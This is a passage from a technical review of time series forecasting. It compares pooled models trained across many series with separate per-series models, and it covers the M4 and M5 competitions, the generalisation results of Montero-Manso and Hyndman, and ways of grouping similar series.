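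Rescaling reduces the problem. The forecaster divides each series by its own recent average, trains the pooled model on the ratios, and multiplies the forecast by that average. If a product's sales rise from 10 a day to 100, the ratios are then much the same before and after the rise. However, the recent average is calculated over a window, and choosing the window's length involves the same compromise between noise and old data.

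Liu, Godahewa and colleagues (2023), in *Handling Concept Drift in Global Time Series Forecasting*, avoid choosing between recent and plentiful data by training two pooled models, one on the last 200 observations of each series and one on everything. In one version of their method, the weight on the recent model is

e_A²/(e_A² + e_R²),

where e_A and e_R are the latest errors of the full-history and recent models. If these are 3 and 1, the recent model gets 90% of the weight for the next forecast. On simulated data with sudden, gradual and incremental changes, the combinations beat both standard statistical methods and single pooled models.

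A single day's error is a noisy guide to which model is better, though. Suppose a patient's mean has risen from 5 to 6, and the recent model forecasts 6 while the full-history model still forecasts 5. With the symptom panel's daily noise, the full-history model would be closer on about 40% of days, and after each of those days it would get the larger weight. Averaging the errors over several days, or over many patients if the change is common to them, would make the weights steadier.

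*On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) found that the best retraining interval for a pooled model making point forecasts was three to four weeks on the M5 retail data and eight to ten weeks on another data set, VN1. For forecasts of a whole range of outcomes, it was about two weeks on M5 and four on VN1. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) found that pooled models often kept their accuracy over a wide range of retraining intervals, and that less frequent retraining did not make their forecasts less stable. A pooled model that takes each product's latest sales as input can follow a change in the level of sales without retraining. It needs retraining when the relation between past and future sales changes, which probably happens more slowly.

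## How can one model forecast dissimilar series?

According to the theory for linear panels, differences between series give a pooled model an excess error that more data cannot remove. It was therefore puzzling that the two most accurate entries in M4, a 2018 forecasting competition, both learned some of their parameters from many series at once. M4's 100,000 series came from finance, macroeconomics and four other fields, at intervals from hourly to yearly, and most were unrelated.

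Flexible models alone were not enough for accurate forecasts. *The M4 Competition* (2018), the organisers' first report, found that the winner's average percentage error was almost 10% lower than that of a benchmark combining simple statistical methods. All six entries that used only machine learning did worse than this benchmark, and only one beat a forecast that repeated the last value with a seasonal adjustment.

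### Individual smoothing with a shared network

Slawek Smyl, a forecaster at Uber, won the M4 competition. Smyl, Ranganathan and Pasqua (2018), in *M4 Forecasting Competition*, explain that neural networks trained across many series tend to average their responses too much, so their forecasts fit individual series too loosely. To correct this, Smyl gave each series a few parameters of its own and let all the series share the rest.

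The individual part is exponential smoothing, which tracks a series' level and seasonal pattern. Smyl (2020), in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*, gives these formulas, written here for monthly data:

lₜ = αyₜ/sₜ + (1 − α)lₜ₋₁

sₜ₊₁₂ = βyₜ/lₜ + (1 − β)sₜ

Here lₜ is the level, sₜ is the seasonal factor for that month, and α and β set how quickly each follows new data. A monthly series has 14 parameters of its own, namely α, β and 12 starting seasonal factors. The forecast then takes three steps:

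1. Divide the series' recent values by its latest level and by the seasonal factors, and take logarithms. Series of very different sizes now look alike.
2. Feed the results to a recurrent neural network whose weights are the same for all the monthly series. Its outputs describe how far the series will move from its current level in each of the next 18 months.
3. Turn the outputs back into ordinary units by multiplying by the series' own level and seasonal factors.

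Suppose a shop's sales have a level of 200 and a December factor of 1.5, and the network's output for December is 0.02. The forecast is e^0.02 × 200 × 1.5 = 306. Training adjusts each series's own parameters and the shared network weights together to minimise the forecast error. This combination of individual and shared parameters resembles the fixed-effects model in econometrics, which has separate intercepts and common slopes.

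The win is weaker evidence for this design than it looks, because the entry had other strengths. It averaged the forecasts of many networks and penalised levels that fluctuated too much. Smyl thinks the entry could conceivably have lost without that penalty. It also used different networks for each frequency, so no single network had to forecast both hourly and yearly data. Its poor forecasts of daily and weekly series hardly affected its score because 95% of the series were monthly, quarterly or yearly.

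Triebe, Passow and colleagues (2025) later used the same division in *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* to forecast the electricity demand of 37 US utilities. In their model, each utility has its own trend and seasonal pattern, and all of them share networks for recent demand and temperature. Its average absolute error was 28% lower than that of a pooled tree model. But when they divided each utility's error by that of a simple benchmark, the two models scored 0.58 and 0.59, so nearly all the gain came from utilities with large errors. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of this division.

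### Pooled trees in the M5 competition

The series in M5, held in 2020, were much more closely related than those in M4. The data were the daily sales of 3,049 Walmart products in 10 stores (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020, *The M5 Accuracy competition*). Entrants had to forecast 42,840 series 28 days ahead, including totals by store, state, category and so on. Unlike in M4, they also had data on prices, promotions and special events.

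The winning entry averaged several LightGBM models, each fitted to a pool of many series. The pools were at three levels of detail, and even in this entry no single model covered every series. Some models forecast each future day directly, and others used their forecast for one day as an input for the next.

Ma and Fildes (2021), in *The performance of the global bottom-up approach in the M5 accuracy competition*, report that each of the top 50 teams beat the organisers' best benchmark by at least 16%. That benchmark was exponential smoothing, fitted separately to each product in each store. Nearly all the leading teams used pooled models.

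Ma and Fildes repeated the exercise on five consecutive four-week periods to check whether this was luck. For individual products in individual stores, a pooled LightGBM model had an error 9% to 11% lower than separate regressions in every period. Unlike the LightGBM model, the regressions did not use past sales as inputs, so pooling may not account for the whole gap. For total sales across all the stores, the same LightGBM model was the best of five methods in one period and the worst in the next, with its error rising from 0.21 to 0.54.

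The reason is that errors can be correlated across products. If the errors for 30,490 products were independent, most of them would cancel in the total. If every pair had a correlation of just 0.01, the variance of the total's error would be about 300 times as large. A pooled model can easily make the same mistake for many products at once, and its training doesn't account for this because it measures each product's error separately.

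M5 shows that pooled models can do well on similar series, as expected. Their success on M4's dissimilar series was puzzling, and Montero-Manso and Hyndman offered an explanation in 2021.

### One function can reproduce many

Their first result is that pooled and individualised methods can produce exactly the same forecasts:

- For any pooled algorithm, there is an individualised algorithm that gives the same forecast for every series in the panel.
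- For any individualised algorithm, there is a pooled algorithm that gives the same forecast for every series in the panel.

The first statement is easy to prove, because an individualised algorithm may return the same function for every series. The second is more surprising. Suppose a clinic has fitted a separate model to each of 100 patients and has one forecast from each model. If all the patients' histories are different, a single function can map each history to that patient's forecast. The simplest such function is a lookup table with 100 rows, and a complicated enough polynomial would also pass through all 100 points.

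The individualised algorithm gives the same forecast to any two patients with identical histories, because it is itself a function of the history and fits the same model to both. A single function can therefore reproduce all the individualised forecasts, since it would fail only if it had to return two values for the same input.

The argument depends on using each series' own past as input. Montero-Manso and Hyndman give the example of predicting ice cream and umbrella sales from temperature alone. On a 25-degree day the two forecasts should be very different, but a single function of temperature cannot give both. Adding past sales to the input solves the problem because the two histories differ.

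The function also needs the whole history as input. If two series have the same last three values but differ before that, separate models fitted to their full records could forecast them differently, but a pooled function with a memory of three values would give both the same forecast. A pooled model therefore needs a longer memory than the individualised models it replaces.

### Two series with opposite dynamics

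A small example shows what the longer memory does. Take two long series,

yₜ = 0.8yₜ₋₁ + εₜ and yₜ = −0.8yₜ₋₁ + εₜ,

where the noise εₜ has a variance of 1. The first series moves slowly, and the second tends to jump from one side of zero to the other. Each has a variance of 1/(1 − 0.8²) = 2.78. Separate models estimate the two coefficients almost exactly, and their error is 1.

A pooled linear model with one lag must use the same slope for both series. The best slope is the average of 0.8 and −0.8, which is zero, so the model always forecasts zero and has an error of 2.78. This is an extreme case of the averaged responses that Smyl and colleagues complained of. A curved function of the last value would do no better, because the last value alone doesn't identify the series. After a value of 2, for example, the right forecast is 1.6 for one series and −1.6 for the other.

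With two lags, the pooled model can use a pattern that both series share. The correlation between values two periods apart is 0.8² = 0.64 in the first series and (−0.8)² = 0.64 in the second. The best pooled forecast is 0.64yₜ₋₂, and its error is 2.78 × (1 − 0.64²) = 1.64. Adding further lags to this linear forecast does not help. Averaged over the two series, the correlations are zero at odd lags and 0.64, 0.64², 0.64³ and so on at even lags, which is the pattern of a single series that depends only on its value two periods earlier.

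A nonlinear model can work out from the history which series it is looking at. Let S be the sum of the products of neighbouring values, y₁y₂ + y₂y₃ + … + y_T₋₁y_T. S is usually positive for the first series and negative for the second. If both series are equally common, the best forecast is

0.8 × tanh(0.8S) × y_T,

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. For the history 1.5, 1.2, 1.4, 1, S is 4.88 and tanh(0.8S) is almost exactly 1, so the forecast is 0.8 times the last value. For the history 1.5, −1.2, 1.4, −1, S is −4.88 and the forecast is −0.8 times the last value. The formula has only one set of parameters, but its effective slope depends on the history.

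| Model | Error |
|---|---|
| Pooled, last value only | 2.78 |
| Pooled, linear, two or more lags | 1.64 |
| Pooled, best nonlinear function of two lags | 1.26 |
| Pooled, best nonlinear function of ten lags | below 1.06 |
| Separate models | 1 |

### Why this does not contradict the permanent bias

Pesaran and colleagues found a permanent excess error in models that use a fixed list of predictors and the same linear formula for every series. In the example, a linear pooled model with two lags has an excess error of 0.64, whether it has a thousand observations or a million. Montero-Manso and Hyndman's result allows the formula to change. Adding lags or using a more flexible function reduces the bias, but adding data without changing the formula does not.

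The patients in the symptom panel differ only in their means, so a longer memory is enough for one model to forecast them all. Suppose the clinic fits one linear model to all the patients, using each patient's last k scores as inputs. As the panel grows, the intercept approaches 40/(k + 8) and each of the k slopes approaches 1/(k + 8).

| Past days used | Excess error, pooled linear model | Excess error, patient's own average |
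|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | – |
| 1 | 0.44 | 4 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The pooled model's excess error is 4/(k + 8), the same as that of the shrunk forecast with k days of data. The model shrinks its forecasts by the right amount without any patient-specific parameters.

For series drawn from a population, the function of the history with the lowest average squared error is the expected next value given that history. This function averages the forecasts from all the parameter values in the population, giving more weight to values that better fit the series so far, as a hierarchical Bayesian model does. An individualised forecast is also a function of the series' history, so it cannot do better on average. In practice, how close a pooled model can get to this function depends on the data available.

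### Counting the functions

Montero-Manso and Hyndman's second result concerns overfitting. A method that chooses among many possible functions is more likely to find one that fits the training data by luck. Let C be the number of functions a method could have chosen for the panel as a whole. With N series and an effective n independent observations in each, and with errors scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

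error on new data < error on training data + √[(log C + log(2/δ))/(2nN)].

The proof has three steps:

1. Take one function chosen in advance. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that its average error on nN independent observations differs from the expected error by t or more. The limit is 2e^(−2nNt²).
2. A method that chooses among C functions could be misled by any of them, so multiply the limit by C.
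3. Set the result equal to δ and solve for t.

Hoeffding's inequality requires the errors to be independent but allows each to have a different distribution, so the result does not require the series to be similar.

Pooled and separate models differ in C. If the clinic chooses one of three candidate models for each of 100 patients, it is choosing among 3¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. If it chooses one of the three for everybody, it has three options. With 30 days per patient and δ = 0.05, the last term of the formula is 0.14 for the separate models and 0.03 for the pooled one. The pooled term would reach 0.14 only if the pooled method chose among about 5 × 10⁴⁷ functions.

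Adding series increases both the complexity of separate models and the number of observations, and the two effects cancel. With 10,000 patients instead of 100, the term is still 0.14 for the separate models but falls to 0.003 for the pooled model. Similarly, in the linear theory, the estimation error of individualised models, h/T, does not depend on the number of series. Heterogeneity affects the other term of the formula, the training error, which is high when a pooled model is too simple for the panel.

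For models that use only a fixed number of past values, the result takes a simple form. A computer normally stores a parameter as a 64-bit number, which can take about 2⁶⁴ values, so a linear model with L lags is one of about 2^(64L) functions. For separate models these numbers multiply and the exponents add. A pooled model with G lags therefore has the same complexity as separate models with L₁, L₂, … lags when

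G = L₁ + L₂ + … + L_N.

A hundred separate models with one lag each are as complex as one pooled model with 100 lags. Montero-Manso and Hyndman conclude that pooled models should use many more lags than forecasters usually give individual models.

In the two-series example, two separate models with one lag each have a total memory of two. The pooled linear model with two lags has the same total memory, but its error is 1.64 instead of 1. Under the equation, both approaches have the same gap between training error and error on new data, so their errors on new data match only if their training errors do too.

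### The experiments of 2021

Montero-Manso and Hyndman tested these ideas with deliberately simple models, most of them linear regressions on past values. They compared these with standard automatic methods that fit a separate model to each series, including ARIMA, exponential smoothing and the Theta method. They measured accuracy by the mean absolute scaled error, which divides a method's average absolute error by that of a simple benchmark forecast.

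M1 Monthly, a test set from the 1980s, has 617 series from many fields. A pooled linear model forecast them better as it was given more lags, improving by almost 30% between 12 and 13 lags, when it could first look back more than a full year. With about 25 lags, it beat all the individualised methods. It had 25 parameters, while the separate ARIMA models had about 1,600 in total.

Pooled linear models also beat the individualised methods on nearly all the other data sets, which ranged from tourism and electricity to web traffic and road use. On the remaining two, both small, they beat two of the three individualised methods. Montero-Manso and Hyndman chose the number of lags from plots of the error on the test data, whereas a real forecaster would have to choose it beforehand. The error usually fell steadily as lags were added, so a forecaster who tested several numbers of lags on earlier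 data would probably have chosen a large one too. For weekly profits from a retailer and monthly sales of car parts, however, adding lags made the forecasts worse, and the authors had no good explanation.

Other experiments increased complexity in different ways:

- **Curved functions.** On M3 Monthly, with 1,428 series, the pooled linear model stayed well behind the individualised methods. Adding squares and products of past values made it slightly worse, but adding third-degree terms helped, and a neural network came close to the individualised methods. The example with coefficients of 0.8 and −0.8 behaves in the same way. Second-degree terms are useless there, and the first useful nonlinear term is y_T²y_T₋₁, which is of the third degree.
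- **Random groups.** They split M4 Monthly into ten groups at random and fitted a pooled linear model to each. The ten models together beat both the single pooled model and the individualised methods. Since the groups were random, the series within a group were no more alike than before. The gain must have come from the extra parameters.
- **Training error.** On the M1, M3, M4 and tourism data, the individualised models fitted the training data better than the pooled ones but lost more accuracy on new data. Their weakness was overfitting, which is what the second result predicts.

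The hardest test used the full M4 set, which combines hourly, daily, weekly, monthly, quarterly and yearly series. The shortest series limited every pooled model to 12 lags. The table gives the one-step-ahead forecast errors.

| Method | Scaled error |
|---|---|
| Separate ARIMA models | 0.762 |
| Separate exponential smoothing models | 0.764 |
| Separate Theta models | 0.775 |
| One linear model | 0.928 |
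| One linear model per frequency | 0.856 |
| One neural network | 0.815 |
| One neural network per frequency | 0.763 |
| One neural network, with frequency and other features as inputs | 0.760 |

The plain pooled models were less accurate than all three individualised methods. The neural network caught up only when it was given information about the type of series, and even then its error was only 0.3% lower than that of separate ARIMA models. Twelve values can be a year of monthly data or half a day of hourly data, and a model given only the values has to infer which.

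### Products that seldom sell

Most of these comparisons used series that change smoothly and judged only a single best guess. But shops and warehouses often carry products that sell nothing on most days, and how much they need to stock depends on how large the next order might be. *Intermittent time series forecasting* (Damato, Rubattu and colleagues, 2026) compared individualised and pooled models on more than 40,000 series of this kind from five data sets: Walmart's sales from M5, an online shop's sales, monthly car sales, car parts, and spare parts for the Royal Air Force.

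Each method had to forecast several quantiles of demand. The 0.9 quantile, for example, is the level that demand should stay below 90% of the time. The five individualised methods ranged from the quantiles of the product's own past sales to an elaborate Bayesian model. The pooled methods included small neural networks, transformers and LightGBM.

The best pooled model, a fairly small network called TiDE, generally beat the best individualised methods at the 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 quantiles. Neither TiDE nor the individualised methods used prices, promotions or other covariates, so TiDE's advantage came from training on other products' sales. On the Walmart data, it beat the individualised methods on every measure. That data set has 30,490 series of more than five years each, so the pooled model had a lot of training data.

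There were exceptions. The quantiles of each part's own history gave the best forecasts at the 0.8 and 0.9 levels for the Royal Air Force's spare parts, which are ordered nearly ten months apart on average and sometimes in very large quantities. They also had the lowest squared error. Individualised methods beat DLinear, the other leading pooled model, on squared error in three of the five data sets.

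The more complex models, LightGBM and the largest networks, took longer to train than the simpler ones, and their results were less accurate or varied more between training runs. Damato and colleagues did little tuning of the neural networks, which may have held back the large ones. They also picked the finalists in each camp by their scores on these same data sets, so both camps look a little better than they would on new data.

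### Where the argument is weak

The first result proves that a suitable function exists, but not that a forecaster can find it. The lookup table for 100 patients reproduces all 100 forecasts but is useless for any other history, including the same patients' histories one day later. The clinic would then need a new table, which it could build only from new individualised forecasts. A pooled model is useful only if training finds a rule that also works for other histories, such as the rule based on S. Whether it does depends on the type of model and the amount of data. For example, regression trees did worse than the linear model on M3 Monthly, although they are more flexible.

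The second result compares guarantees against overfitting, and a better guarantee does not always mean a lower error. On the full M4 set, a linear model with 12 coefficients has a far better guarantee than 100,000 ARIMA models, but its error was 22% higher because it fitted the training data poorly. Montero-Manso and Hyndman describe the bounds behind these guarantees as necessarily loose and recommend testing models on held-out data.

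A count of functions also exaggerates the complexity of well-designed individualised methods. Exponential smoothing has few parameters, and many of their possible values would never be chosen. In the symptom panel, shrinkage and the patients' own averages both give 100 separate estimates, so a simple count of parameters would not distinguish them, although shrinkage is far more accurate when records are short.

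The guarantee covers the average over the panel and may not hold for each series. Montero-Manso and Hyndman show that, for any single series, an individualised model has a better worst-case guarantee than a pooled one if both are chosen from the same set of functions. This is because the pooled model also has to fit the other series.

The assumption that the series are independent matters most for related series. If the errors of any two series have a correlation of 0.05, then 100 series contain about as much information on the average error as 17 independent ones, and adding more series can never raise that number above 20. The Walmart sales series in M5 are strongly correlated, so the guarantee does not cover them. The pooled models' strong results there probably owe more to similar demand patterns and shared price and promotion data.

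The formula also applies only to groups chosen before anyone looks at the data, like the random tenths of M4 Monthly. Sorting series by how they behave means choosing among a vast number of possible groupings, which adds complexity that the formula leaves out.

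## How should similar series be found and grouped?

Separate models for random groups of M4's monthly series beat a single pooled model. Grouping similar series should help more, because each model's parameters then average over fewer differences. But two series whose plots look alike may still need different forecasts.

### Three kinds of similarity

Two series can have the same shape even though different rules link their past to their future. Suppose patients A and B both have a long-run average of 5, and both scored 5, 5, 5 and 8 on the last four evenings. Patient A's fluctuations disappear overnight, as in the symptom panel, so the best forecast for tomorrow is 5. For patient B, 80% of any deviation from the average remains the next evening, so the best forecast is 5 + 0.8 × 3 = 7.4.

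Conversely, if two patients both follow B's rule but have their bad spells in different weeks, their scores are uncorrelated and their plots look nothing alike. One model with a slope of 0.8 is still right for both.

A third kind of similarity is the response to covariates. Two patients' records may look the same until their doctor raises the dose and only one improves. In the Alberta electricity data of Ahmadi and colleagues, consumers in two of the 42 planning areas used less power at price peaks, about 6% less in one area and 5% less in the other. A pooled model would probably underestimate the price effect there if load in most other areas did not respond to price.

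Each distance measure captures a different kind of similarity. Dynamic time warping compares shapes by stretching and compressing the time axis of one series until it lines up with the other as closely as possible, then adding up the remaining gaps. Comparing autocorrelations, the correlations between a series and its own earlier values, would separate A from B given a long enough record. Shape matters more when series follow a common course, such as recovery after an operation, because a patient who is further along shows what may come next for the others.

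### How much do different rules matter?

Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara (2020), in *Global Models for Time Series Forecasting*, define relatedness by the second kind of similarity. They simulated the series, so they knew the rule behind each one. In some panels all 100 series followed the same rule with the same coefficients, and in others each series had its own coefficients. They averaged results over 100 or 1,000 simulated panels for each setting.

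The table shows the average percentage error for three of their five rules. The threshold rule switches between linear formulas when an earlier value crosses a limit. The Mackey–Glass equation can produce chaotic series. Errors can be compared within a row but not between rows.

| Rule | Length | Coefficients | Separate linear models | Pooled linear | Pooled LightGBM | Pooled recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
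| Linear | 18 | same | 19.5 | 17.7 | 19.3 | 18.1 |
| Linear | 180 | same | 21.2 | 21.1 | 21.7 | 21.2 |
| Linear | 180 | different | 20.0 | 21.7 | 21.9 | 20.9 |
| Threshold | 240 | same | 25.1 | 24.5 | 23.8 | 23.7 |
| Threshold | 240 | different | 27.2 | 26.7 | 25.8 | 25.9 |
| Mackey–Glass | 240 | same | 8.0 | 7.8 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Mackey–Glass | 240 | different | 10.9 | 12.0 | 9.6 | 6.8 |

When all the series followed the same linear rule, pooling cut the error by 9% with 18 observations and by almost nothing with 180. When the coefficients differed, separate linear models were best for the linear rule, but the recurrent network came within 5% of them. For the two nonlinear rules, the flexible pooled models did best even though no two series had the same coefficients.

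The separate models in the table are linear, so part of their disadvantage on the nonlinear rules comes from using the wrong formula. But on the threshold series with different coefficients, separate models with the correct threshold formula had the highest error of all, 29.1, because 240 observations were too few to estimate them.

If all the series follow one rule, how the data are divided among them makes little difference. With the linear rule, the recurrent network had an error of 18.0 when trained on one series of 1,800 values and 18.1 when trained on 100 series of 18 values.

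Hewamalage and colleagues also simulated panels with four sets of coefficients and gave the models a label showing which set each series came from. The label reduced the recurrent network's error from 38.3 to 36.7 and LightGBM's from 37.4 to 37.1. It did not help the pooled linear model, because a label in a linear formula can shift the level of the forecast but cannot change the slopes. They did not test a separate model for each group. In practice, a forecaster would also have to find the groups first.

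### Grouping by features or coefficients

The commonest approach is to describe each series by a few numbers and group series whose numbers are close. With the k-means algorithm, the forecaster goes through these steps:

1. Compute the features of each series, such as its mean, its variance, the strength of its seasonal pattern and its autocorrelations, and put them on a common scale.
2. Choose the number of groups K and pick K starting points at random.
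3. Assign each series to the nearest point.
4. Move each point to the average of the series assigned to it, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the groups stop changing.
5. Train one pooled model for each group.

The features used for clustering must capture the differences that matter for the forecast. For example, the two series with slopes of 0.8 and −0.8 have the same mean and variance, so clustering on those two features could not tell them apart.

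Ahmadi and colleagues avoided choosing features by hand. They fitted a separate model to each area's load, grouped the areas by the fitted coefficients or feature importances, and trained a pooled model for each group. Their other method, for decision trees, groups individual hours instead of whole areas, so hours from one area can belong to different groups. It measures the distance between hours by giving more weight to the inputs that matter most in a pooled model.

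They trained on hourly data from 2011 to 2022 and forecast each hour of 2023 one hour ahead. The table gives the average absolute error as a percentage of an area's peak load. Ridge is a linear regression that penalises large coefficients, and XGBoost is a tree model similar to LightGBM.

| Model | Separate | One pooled | Areas grouped by coefficients | Hours grouped by weighted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
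| Ridge | 2.14 | 2.19 | 2.15 | 2.19 |
| XGBoost | 2.35 | 2.28 | 2.26 | 2.23 |
| LightGBM | 2.35 | 2.28 | 2.27 | 2.22 |

Grouping the areas recovered most of the accuracy that ridge regression had lost through pooling, but the separate ridge models were still the most accurate of all. Each was fitted to about 100,000 hours of data, so pooling had little estimation error to remove. Grouping the hours reduced the pooled tree models' errors by a little over 2%.

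Separately estimated coefficients are a poor basis for grouping when the series are short. *Time series clustering based on prediction accuracy of global forecasting models* (López-Oriona, Montero-Manso and Vilar, 2023) simulated 20 series from each of three linear rules and scored how well different methods recovered the three groups, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect. Clustering on the coefficients scored 0.88 with 400 observations per series but 0.33 with 50. Clustering on general features scored 0.22 with 50 observations.

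### Grouping by forecast error

López-Oriona and colleagues propose using the forecasts themselves to form the groups:

1. Divide the series into K groups at random.
2. Train one pooled model for each group.
3. Forecast every series with every model, and move each series to the group whose model forecasts it best.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups stop changing.

Suppose ten long series have a slope of 0.8 and ten have a slope of −0.8. If a random split puts six of the first type and four of the second in group 1, and the reverse in group 2, the pooled slopes are 0.16 and −0.16. Both are far from the true slopes, but a series with a slope of 0.8 has an error of 2.14 under group 1's model and 3.56 under group 2's. All ten series of that type therefore move to group 1, and the others move to group 2. In the next round the slopes are 0.8 and −0.8, and the error is 1, the unavoidable minimum.

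In the simulation with 50 observations per series, this method scored 0.99, because each model learned from many series. It was also tested on hourly pedestrian counts from a Melbourne street on 363 days. With two groups, it largely separated working days from weekends. Its average error for the last five hours of the day was 370 pedestrians, compared with 535 for a single model. López-Oriona and colleagues highlighted the number of lags at which the groups best matched the calendar, so a forecaster could expect a somewhat weaker match.

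Refitting the models can raise the total error, and the algorithm can then cycle without settling, so López-Oriona and colleagues stop it after several rounds without improvement and keep the best grouping. The result also depends on the random start, so they ran the algorithm five times for each simulated panel. Very flexible models overfit easily, so with these the forecaster has to choose the groups on data that the models have not seen.

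Ma, López-Oriona and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Multivariate Time Series under Predictive Heterogeneity*, build this last precaution into their method and add a fallback to the pooled model. They split each series by date into training, validation and test periods. They first train one pooled model, then train the group models on the training period with a penalty that pulls them towards the pooled model, a form of shrinkage. They assign each series to a group based on its errors in the validation period. Once the groups stop changing, they compare each group's model with the pooled model on the group's validation data. If the group's model is worse, all its members return to the pooled model. Finally, they refit the models on the training and validation periods together and use the test data once.

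This was tested on two sets of traffic data from the San Francisco Bay Area. One has speeds at 325 detectors on 180 days, and the other has lane occupancy at 963 sensors on 440 days. Each day is one series with hundreds of components. The table shows how much using seven groups reduced the squared error relative to the single pooled model, and the share of days that returned to that model. All three ways of grouping included the return rule.

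| Grouping | Speed, 5 minutes ahead | Speed, 30 minutes ahead | Returned | Occupancy, 10 minutes ahead | Occupancy, 60 minutes ahead | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8% | 11% | 29% | 1% | 0% | 86% |
| By mean and standard deviation | 11% | 15% | 37% | 8% | 7% | 26% |
| By validation error | 18% | 24% | 0% | 17% | 25% | 0% |

The return rule protects only partially. With two random groups, half of the occupancy days returned to the pooled model, yet the error 60 minutes ahead was still 20% higher than with no groups. With three groups chosen by validation error, no days returned, and the error at that horizon was 12% higher. The rule compares errors only one step ahead, but in both cases most or all of the increase in error occurred further ahead.

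The test was also easier than ordinary forecasting in one respect. Ma and colleagues split every day by time of day, so the models were trained on the early hours of later days before they forecast the end of an earlier one.

### Averaging over groupings

The number of groups and the random starting point are both somewhat arbitrary, and a series near the border between two groups may switch when either changes. A forecaster can reduce this dependence by grouping the panel several times, with different numbers of groups or starting points, and fitting a pooled model to each group in every grouping. The final forecast for each series is the average of its forecasts across the groupings.

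If five groupings give forecasts with the same excess error, and their deviations from the best forecast have a correlation of 0.5, the average forecast has 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 times the excess error of a single grouping. Averaging requires more training, since groupings with two, three, four, five and six groups need 20 models in total.

### Nearest neighbours

A clinic can also forecast a patient without fixed groups by finding the most similar past patients. It compares the patient's record so far with the early part of each past patient's record, picks the k closest matches, and averages what happened to those patients next.

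In the symptom panel, suppose the clinic has very many earlier patients and picks those whose first eight days have the same average as the new patient's. These neighbours' true means lie, on average, halfway between that average and 5, so averaging their later scores gives the right amount of shrinkage without a formula. But each neighbour's next score includes a day's noise. The excess error is 4.5 with one neighbour and 0.46 with 20, hardly better than the pooled forecast's 0.5. Averaging each neighbour's next 30 days reduces the excess error with 20 neighbours to 0.27, close to the 0.25 from shrinkage.

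*Patient Similarity Computation for Clinical Decision Support* (Sana, Masud and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to choose neighbours when records contain many kinds of data. It uses the records of 4,418 heart and circulation patients from an intensive-care database. The method first clusters patients on background data such as age, weight and type of admission. Within the patient's cluster, it compares 18 series, including heart rate and blood pressure, by dynamic time warping, then combines the 18 sets of distances to pick the most similar patient. Clustering first saves computing time, because time warping is slow on long series. Sana and colleagues used the neighbours to predict diagnoses, so their results do not show whether neighbours chosen this way would give good forecasts of a patient's heart rate over the next few hours.

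### Groups fixed in advance

A forecaster can use groups that already exist, such as diagnoses, product categories or industries, instead of searching for them. Roshka (2026), in *Global Persistence, Local Residual Structure*, did this for company investment. The panel has 93 quarterly series from 2005 to 2025. Of these, 82 are the investment ratios of large US companies, ranked against one another each quarter, and 11 are economic and institutional series such as oil prices and interest rates.

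The model has two stages. The first gives each series its own mean but uses the same slope on the previous value for all of them. The second forecasts what is left over from a few patterns that the series share. In the ungrouped version, all 93 series share the same patterns. In the grouped version, three blocks have their own patterns: technology and healthcare companies, diversified companies, and the economic and institutional series. The other 34 series keep the common patterns.

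Grouping raised the share of variance explained from 0.630 to 0.677 and improved it in each of the ten test years. About 72% of the gain came from the technology and healthcare block. For the diversified companies, the first stage alone explained a share of 0.415. Adding the common patterns reduced this to 0.392, while the block's own patterns raised it to 0.449. Also giving each block its own first-stage slope reduced the overall share to 0.661, so the best model pooled the first-stage slope and grouped only the patterns.

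Roshka repeated the exercise with 1,000 random partitions into blocks of the same sizes. The random partitions lowered the share by 0.004 on average, and the best one raised it by 0.023, half the gain from the real blocks. Random groups had helped on M4, but each of those groups had thousands of series. These blocks had 11 to 34 series and a few years of quarterly data.

The gain from grouping depended on how much the series differed in how they depended on their own past. For 146 companies, grouping changed the share by −0.003 when Roshka measured investment relative to revenue and by +0.018 when it was relative to assets. Roshka attributes the difference to a wider spread of autoregressive behaviour in the second measure.

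In a British and European panel, the common slope was 0.47. The two blocks furthest from it were the economic and institutional series, at 0.91, and healthcare, at 0.18. Giving each block its own slope raised the share explained by about 0.10 for both of these, but lowered it by 0.09 for consumer companies, whose slope of 0.40 was close to the common one. A block's distance from the common slope was loosely related to its gain, since industrial companies gained 0.05 with a slope of 0.44, almost equal to the common one.

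### What grouping costs

Roshka picked the three blocks from ten candidates after seeing results for the same years used to measure the gain, so the gain could partly reflect luck. As a check, Roshka chose blocks again using only data up to 2014 and tested them on 2015 to 2024. This produced seven blocks and a gain of 0.050, slightly more than before. That is good evidence that the gain is real, although someone who knew the data drew up the list of ten candidates. The British and European result is less secure. The gain was 0.017 with a three-year training window, which Roshka selected by comparing window lengths on the test years, but 0.008 with the five-year window of the US study.

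The risk is greater when an algorithm assigns every series to a group. There are 5¹⁰⁰ ways to assign 100 patients to five models, the same number as if each patient's model were chosen separately from five candidates. With 30 days of data per patient, the last term in Montero-Manso and Hyndman's formula for the error on new data is then about 0.17, compared with 0.03 for choosing one of three models for everybody.

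Splitting the series into K equal groups also leaves each model with 1/K of the data, so its estimation error is about K times as large. For a two-parameter model fitted to 100 patients with 30 days each, using five groups instead of pooling raises the estimation error from about 0.003 to only 0.013. For a 300-parameter model, it raises the error from roughly 0.4 to at least 2. Even perfect groups could not make up for that increase, because differences between patients add only 0.5 to the pooled error.

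The third drawback is that short records put patients in the wrong group. Suppose half the clinic's patients have a personal mean of 4.29 and half have one of 5.71, which keeps the population mean at 5 and the variance between patients at 0.5. The clinic knows both means and assigns each patient to the nearer one. The excess error is 0 for a patient in the right group and 2 for a patient in the wrong group.

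| Days per patient | Patients in the wrong group | Excess error, grouped | Excess error, pooled | Excess error, shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24% | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 16% | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 8% | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 30 | 3% | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.11 |

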